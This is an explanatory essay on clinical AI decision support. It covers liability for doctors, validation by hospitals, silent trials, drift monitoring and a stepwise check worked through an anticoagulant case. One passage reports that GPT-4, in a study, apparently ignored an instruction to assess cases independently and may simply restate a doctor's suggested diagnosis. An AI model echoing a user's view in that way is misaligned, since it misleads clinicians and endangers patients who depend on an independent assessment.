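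Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Jurors may therefore be more willing to accept reliance on AI than Price and colleagues' legal analysis implies.

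Rejecting a correct AI warning looks much worse. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain haemorrhage or lung cancer. In the haemorrhage case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI had detected the haemorrhage. When the AI had missed it too, the figure was about 50%, but chance could explain the difference from 56%.

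These participants decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. The participants also knew about the haemorrhage, which makes the AI's warning look more convincing than it would have at the time. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts, but the comparison between groups is more informative because the versions were assigned at random.

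At the rate Wong and colleagues found in Michigan, about 88 in 100 sepsis alerts would be false. A doctor who examined those 100 patients and decided against sepsis in all of them would usually be right, but each of the other 12 would have a record showing that the software had warned her. Fear of that record could lead her to give antibiotics after every alert, which might protect her in court but would harm some of her patients.

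Information about the system's errors can reduce this pressure. Participants in Bernstein and colleagues' study tended to judge the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Validation results could therefore help a doctor decide how much weight to give an alert and later explain why she rejected it. If hospitals can no longer count on developers to provide source attributes, their doctors may not have those results for either purpose.

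### The hospital and the developer

A patient may also sue the hospital, for example for installing an alert without testing it locally or failing to train staff. Holding the hospital liable too fits the evidence on sepsis models better than blaming only the doctor. A threshold that works at one hospital can produce mostly false alarms at another, and no doctor can discover this on a night shift. The hospital chose the software and the threshold, and it has the data needed to check them.

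Claims against developers are harder to predict. The AMA says developers are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. As an association of doctors, it has an interest in this outcome, but the argument has some merit when a doctor could not have detected the fault. A developer may reply that the doctor was supposed to check. The fourth criterion in section 520 could strengthen that reply, because software avoids device regulation partly on the understanding that clinicians will not rely primarily on its recommendations. It also becomes easier to argue that the doctor should have noticed an error when the software shows more information.

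European law makes it easier to hold the developer responsible. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A patient harmed by defective software doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The patient must still show that a defect is at least likely. If software correctly estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the estimate isn't defective just because she turns out to have sepsis.

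### Prescriptions without a doctor's review

All these rules assume that a clinician reviews the software's output before it affects the patient. Since January 2026, however, a pilot programme in Utah has allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew routine prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal beforehand. Controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, are excluded. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone in that class.

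A renewal is usually safer than a first prescription because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But if a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since her last visit, the usual dose of a blood pressure drug may no longer suit her, and no doctor will see the software's reasons before it renews the prescription. The case for using the system therefore has to depend much more on the system's test results and on monitoring how patients fare afterwards.

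Responsibility also has to move to the company and the state that authorised it, since it would make little sense to discipline a doctor for failing to question a renewal she never saw. The AMA opposes this arrangement in principle. In June 2026 its delegates voted to seek laws that would allow autonomous AI only at the direction of the treating physician and with auditable data on safety and efficacy. They also asked the association to study whether and how states might license AI to perform clinical functions.

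## How can a clinician check a recommendation before acting on it?

A clinician often has only minutes to review a recommendation, while the hospital had months to review the system before switching it on. Many faults show up only across hundreds of patients, so the hospital has to look for those. The clinician is better placed to notice when a recommendation doesn't fit the patient in front of her.

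### What the hospital checks before adoption

The hospital starts with the published studies, which it can appraise with GRADE and whose results it can convert into a predictive value for its own wards. It also has to make sure the studies tested the version it is buying. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model cites company figures showing that, by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first. A hospital that runs the first version can't rely on the better results of the second.

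Next, staff test the system on the hospital's own past patients. They take records with known outcomes, cut each one off at the point when the system would have made its prediction, run the system and count its errors. Without the cut-off, the system could use test results that weren't available at the time. In Michigan's analysis of past hospital stays, the first version had an AUC of 0.63, well below the developer's figure. A small hospital may have too few cases for a precise estimate. If the system detects 40 of 50 past sepsis cases, its true sensitivity could be from about 66% to 90%.

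Stored records also can't show whether the system will receive the right data once it is live. To check this, the hospital needs a silent run, in which the system scores current patients but clinicians don't see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery.

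| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent run, after the team corrected the images | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent run, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney. It therefore missed no blockages, and a hospital that looked only at sensitivity would not have noticed the problem. The team found that the new patients were younger than the original ones (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and more often had the blockage on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. Most of the problem was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

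The team measured the 0.85 on the same patients in whom it had found the fault, so the second silent run is better evidence that the correction worked. That run covered 711 observations of kidneys, 75 of them with a blockage. At the sensitivity and specificity in the table, the model would have flagged about 73 of those 75 and 293 of the others, so only one flag in five would have been correct. The team also compared groups of patients and found that specificity was 60% for swelling on the right side but 48% on the left, a difference that a single overall figure would not have shown.

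A silent run can also show how steady a system is. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, with the model's results calculated for each month. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, about choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, recommends recording missing data, delays and how often the model is used on patients it has no basis for assessing.

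Hospitals have little guidance on how to do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles, included 75 and found no formal guidelines. Nearly all the studies reported metrics such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against clinicians' findings about the patients. Without that check, a team may only learn how well the model agrees with the record's codes, which can be wrong.

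### Setting the threshold and watching for decline

The hospital then decides how high a score must be to trigger an alert. Suppose a correct alert brings a benefit B and a false one does harm H, such as an unnecessary test or an interruption. At a risk of p, the expected benefit is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p = H / (H + B)

If the staff think a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, they should set the threshold at a 10% risk. This works only if the predicted risks are well calibrated. Many scores, including Epic's, aren't risks, so the hospital has to find out which score corresponds to a 10% risk among its own patients.

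The hospital also has to decide how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. At the four health systems in the 2026 study of Epic's second version, clinicians would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one that sepsis followed within four hours. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, they would have had to evaluate only four to eight. Clinicians who want warning of an emergency will care about the four-hour figures. They may also want to know how much time the alerts gain them. Correct alerts preceded the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan.

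After adoption, a system can become less accurate as patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Engineers call this drift, and clinicians may not notice it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, all German-speaking, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Only six participants reported a decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable.

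This decline was much steeper than most hospitals will see, and a slower one would probably be even harder to notice. The hospital therefore has to monitor results itself. Suppose 25% of its sepsis alerts are normally correct. In a month with 100 alerts, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 17% to 33%, so a fall to 12% would be worth investigating. In a month with 20 alerts, anything from one to nine correct alerts could be chance, so staff would have to combine several months of results. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how AI systems fare after development, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

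### How the system does on similar patients

By this point the hospital knows a lot about the system's errors and has to decide what to tell the doctor. A single accuracy figure is the easiest to provide, but it may not help her much in making decisions.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of performance information on 272 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. The participants were members of the public, and the task was not medical. They read a person's age, job, education and similar details, then guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups saw an AI's predictions, which were right for about 32 of the 40 people in the main task. A fifth group had no AI.

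| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, plus its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction, plus the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, plus overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To produce the figure for similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict the AI's errors. This model sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the person's group, for example 82.5% of the time.

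Participants did significantly better than those without AI when they saw either the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people, but not when they saw only its overall accuracy. This is weaker evidence for showing accuracy for similar people than it seems, because the gap between that group and the overall-accuracy group was only 1.9 percentage points, less than one extra correct guess in 40, and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

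Both kinds of information also misled people in some cases. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the extra figure was appropriately low in half of them and misleadingly high in the other half. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure followed the AI less often when the figure was low, and more often when it was misleadingly high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores*, a 2026 article that shares four of its five authors with the study, argues for giving physicians the system's record on similar cases. It draws on a 272-participant experiment, apparently this one, and describes the information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Behzad and colleagues' results don't support that description. Participants who saw the similar-case figure followed the AI's overconfident errors more often than those who saw only its prediction,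 and slightly but not significantly less often than those who saw the confidence score.

The idea is still worth testing on clinicians, since a doctor on a surgical ward needs to know how often the alert is right after planned operations, not across the whole hospital. But it only works if the hospital has enough such patients. If five of the last 20 alerts on that ward were right, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so the screen should show that the 25% is based on only 20 alerts.

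### A check for one patient

With that information, or without it, the doctor still has to decide about her patient. She could work through seven steps:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Form a judgement before reading the AI's | Experiments with conflicting results |
| 2. Confirm that the patient falls within the intended use | Interviews, and failures of systems that people used outside it |
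| 3. Verify the inputs | Known errors in records and data feeds |
| 4. Open the decisive source | Measured error rates in citations |
| 5. Apply the evidence to this patient's risks and wishes | The principles of evidence-based medicine |
| 6. Look for what would change the decision | Clinical reasoning |
| 7. Seek a test or a second opinion if doubt remains | Ordinary clinical practice |

The first step is the only one for which the experiments described here compare clinicians who took it with clinicians who did not. The other steps are advice, though some address well-documented errors.

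The argument for judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation comes from experiments such as the mammogram study in *Augmentation or erosion*, in which a wrong suggestion led even very experienced readers to give wrong ratings where they would usually have been right. A doctor who has already committed to an answer should be harder to sway. In a randomised experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers were less easily misled when they judged first, but the results from professional diagnosticians are less encouraging.

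In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers with the image, while others had to record their own first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its answers from the start did marginally better overall.

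In a 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss them. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Physicians who consulted the AI from the start averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75%, then 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

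In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. In the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time after seeing its answer, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. Their own first answers had not become significantly worse over the experiment, but they gave up correct ones after seeing the AI's. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they remembered the 96% and blamed themselves.

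On this evidence, judging first doesn't reliably make doctors more accurate. I would still have them do it except in an emergency, because the later steps need a judgment to compare with the recommendation, and it adds little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time, and physicians in Everett's study took an average of 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they didn't. The doctor should then change her answer only if she can name a fact or an argument she had missed, not merely because the AI disagrees.

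The doctor should also get the AI's assessment before telling it her own. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", the AI may restate her opinion instead of assessing the case independently.

For the second step, she needs to know which patients the system is for. The clinicians and AI experts Mingels interviewed wanted to compare the patient with the people in the training data. One clinician thought results from a Dutch population would probably apply to his own patients, but wanted to see that population's characteristics first. The AI described to participants in the heart-sound experiment was trained on recordings from 1,500 people, none older than 21. Its 96% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how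 well it would work for an 80-year-old with a stiff heart valve.

To verify the inputs, the doctor should check the few facts that matter most against the patient, a monitor or the original report. She should look at the units, whose result it is, and the date, since a blood pressure may be from last year. She can't detect a fault like the file format in Toronto this way, which is one reason for the silent run.

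A clinician needs to open only the source that would change her decision if it didn't support the recommendation. For a treatment, this is usually a trial or a guideline. Citations often fail to support the sentence beside them, so she should find the passage itself and check that it supports the LLM's claim. She should also check that the edition is current and that the source hasn't been retracted. Searching for the title and "retracted" takes a few seconds. Then she should look at which patients the study included and which it left out.

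In the fifth step, the doctor uses a result for a group to estimate the likely benefit and harm for the patient, who may value them differently from the doctor. In the sixth, the doctor asks what finding would change her decision, and looks for that rather than for more support for the recommendation. For the woman with the new hip, a fast pulse that settles with pain relief would weaken the case for sepsis.

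If the clinician is still unsure, a test helps only if its result could change what she does. A second opinion is most useful from a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer, because one who has may also find it persuasive and repeat it.

### An anticoagulant for an 82-year-old

An invented case shows what a clinician can find by following these steps. An 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Her doctor asks an LLM whether she needs an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The LLM advises dabigatran and cites the drug's main trial. The doctor already thought an anticoagulant was probably right at this age but had not chosen one.

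The general-purpose LLM has no list of patients for whom it is suitable, so the doctor treats its answer as an argument to check, starting with the inputs. The record gives the patient's weight as 119 kg, but the patient is tiny. Someone had entered her weight in pounds, and the correct figure is 54 kg.

The kidneys remove much of the dabigatran from the body, and doctors commonly estimate how well they work from age, weight and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For a woman, with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, the formula is

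clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

Her creatinine is 1.4.

| | Weight of 119 kg (wrong) | Weight of 54 kg (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated clearance | 58 ml per minute | 26 ml per minute |
| Dabigatran under its European label | Permitted | Contraindicated, because clearance is below 30 |
| Usual dose of apixaban, an alternative | 5 mg twice a day | 2.5 mg twice a day |

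The correction reverses the advice to give dabigatran. It also halves the dose of apixaban, the obvious alternative, because the label specifies the lower dose for patients who meet two of three criteria, and she is both over 80 and under 60 kg. The LLM's reasoning was sound, but a doctor who looked only at the screen would have received the same confident answer with the same genuine reference.

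Checking the source would have given the doctor a second chance to catch the problem. The main trial of dabigatran, published in 2009, excluded people with a clearance below 30. It also compared dabigatran with warfarin, an older anticoagulant, so it doesn't show how many strokes the drug prevents compared with no treatment. The main apixaban trial, from 2011, excluded people with a clearance below 25, so this woman would only just have qualified.

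For the benefit over no treatment, the doctor can use a 2007 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues. In the six trials that compared warfarin with a placebo or no treatment, it reduced strokes by 64%, or about two thirds. The doctor has to assume that apixaban does about as well, which its comparison with warfarin supports. If the woman's risk of a stroke is 4% a year without treatment, then

strokes avoided = 4 × 0.64 ≈ 2.6 per 100 patients a year

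Assuming a yearly stroke risk of 4%, about 39 patients like her would have to take the drug for a year to prevent one stroke. At a yearly risk of 1%, the drug would prevent only 0.6 strokes per 100 patients each year, and at 8%, about five.

The doctor weighs this benefit against the risk of serious bleeding. Suppose the drug causes 1.5 extra major bleeds per 100 patients like her each year. Treatment then prevents more strokes than it causes bleeds, but the two are not equally bad. Many strokes leave permanent disability, whereas many major bleeds come from the gut and heal, though bleeding into the brain can be as bad as any stroke. On these figures, the woman would be better off without the drug only if she considered an average major bleed more than 1.7 times as bad as a stroke. If she has bled from a stomach ulcer and her extra risk is 4 per 100 instead, treatment makes sense only if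 she considers a bleed less than about two thirds as bad as a stroke. The LLM can't make this comparison for her, so the doctor has to ask her how she weighs the two.

Her other drugs matter too. The ibuprofen she takes for her knees makes bleeding more likely, and stopping it could lower her risk. The doctor also asks whether anyone else has prescribed her something recently. If another hospital had started her on apixaban last month and the list didn't show it, the advice to start an anticoagulant would be dangerous whatever her weight.

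Then the doctor looks for anything else that would change the plan. She checks that a heart tracing really showed atrial fibrillation, since the whole argument depends on it. A mechanical heart valve would rule out both dabigatran and apixaban. A low blood count could mean that the woman is already bleeding somewhere. The last kidney test is five months old, so the doctor orders a new one with a blood count and asks a pharmacist to confirm the dose. Waiting two days for the results is worthwhile to avoid the wrong drug, since it carries a stroke risk of about 1 in 4,600 if strokes are spread evenly over the year.

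### Where the check falls short

This took perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, which is reasonable for a drug that the woman may take for the rest of her life, but a doctor can't spend that long on every alert. Even at two minutes each, checking 30 recommendations in a shift takes an hour. When checking is hard, people tend to skip it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred to software more as its output became harder to verify. Designers can help by putting the decisive inputs, with their dates and units, next to the recommendation, because a link to the full record leaves the doctor to find them.

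In an emergency, most of the checking has to happen beforehand. The hospital can decide what staff should do when the alert fires, based on how often the alert is right at that hospital. The doctor then only has to confirm that this is the right patient, that the patient is as ill as the alert implies, and that no allergy or other problem makes the first treatment dangerous. The doctor can do the remaining checks an hour later, when the blood results are back, and stop any antibiotics already started if the illness turns out to have another cause.

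Clinicians can't check some findings by eye. For example, some programs estimate from a normal-looking heart tracing whether a person has atrial fibrillation at other times. No cardiologist can see the sign these programs use, even if an explanation colours part of the tracing. She can still confirm that the tracing is from the right patient and of good quality, then look for the rhythm itself with a monitor that the patient wears for some weeks. Until the monitor shows atrial fibrillation, the program's estimate justifies further testing but not treatment.

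That option depends on having a monitor. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, note that clinicians in poorer countries often can't order a confirmatory test or ask a specialist, and that time is arguably their scarcest resource. They conclude that explanations matter more there. I'm less sure, because an explanation nobody can test may be just as persuasive when it is wrong. Evidence from similar clinics would be more useful, but there is very little of it. In a review they cite, all the evaluations of AI in clinical settings took place in high-income countries, and 91% were in secondary or tertiary care. Where nobody can confirm a result, a clinician can at least choose an action she can undo and see the patient again soon.

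The most awkward limit of checking is that the doctor may be worse at the task than the system. When the AI in the heart-sound experiment was right 90% of the time, participants who used it were right 81% of the time, so they must have overruled some correct answers. GPT-4 alone also had a higher average score than either group of physicians in Everett's study, although chance could explain the difference. If a system has proved more accurate than doctors at reading scans, a doctor who rereads the scan and goes with her own reading will often make the result worse.

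A clinician can still help the patient by checking what the system does not. The program that reads the scan doesn't check whether the scan belongs to the right patient, whether that patient had surgery there last year or whether they would refuse the operation. The more accurate the system is, the better the clinician's reason for overruling it should be. A fact that the system lacked is a good reason. If she has only a different impression of the same image, that is a poor reason, and a third reader or another test is safer than relying on either opinion.

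### How much checking is enough

The effort should depend on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Recommended action | If the recommendation is wrong | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| See this patient next | Another patient waits a few minutes | Go and look |
| Give antibiotics now for suspected septic shock | She gets drugs she didn't need, and the real cause may go untreated | Identity, allergies and a quick examination, then the remaining steps after the first dose |
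| Start a long-term anticoagulant | A serious bleed or a preventable stroke, perhaps months later | All seven steps, and a wait for the kidney test |
| Remove an organ | The patient cannot get it back | All seven steps, and a specialist who has not seen the AI's answer |

The woman can stop taking her anticoagulant at any time, but stopping won't reverse a bleed into the brain, so the drug is closer to the operation than to the antibiotic in how reversible it is.

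Recommendations to do nothing also belong in the table, and they are easy to miss because following them takes no effort. If software wrongly rates a patient with chest pain as low risk and the doctor sends him home, nobody will be watching him. She should check the rating as carefully as a recommendation to admit him, and tell him which symptoms mean he should come back.
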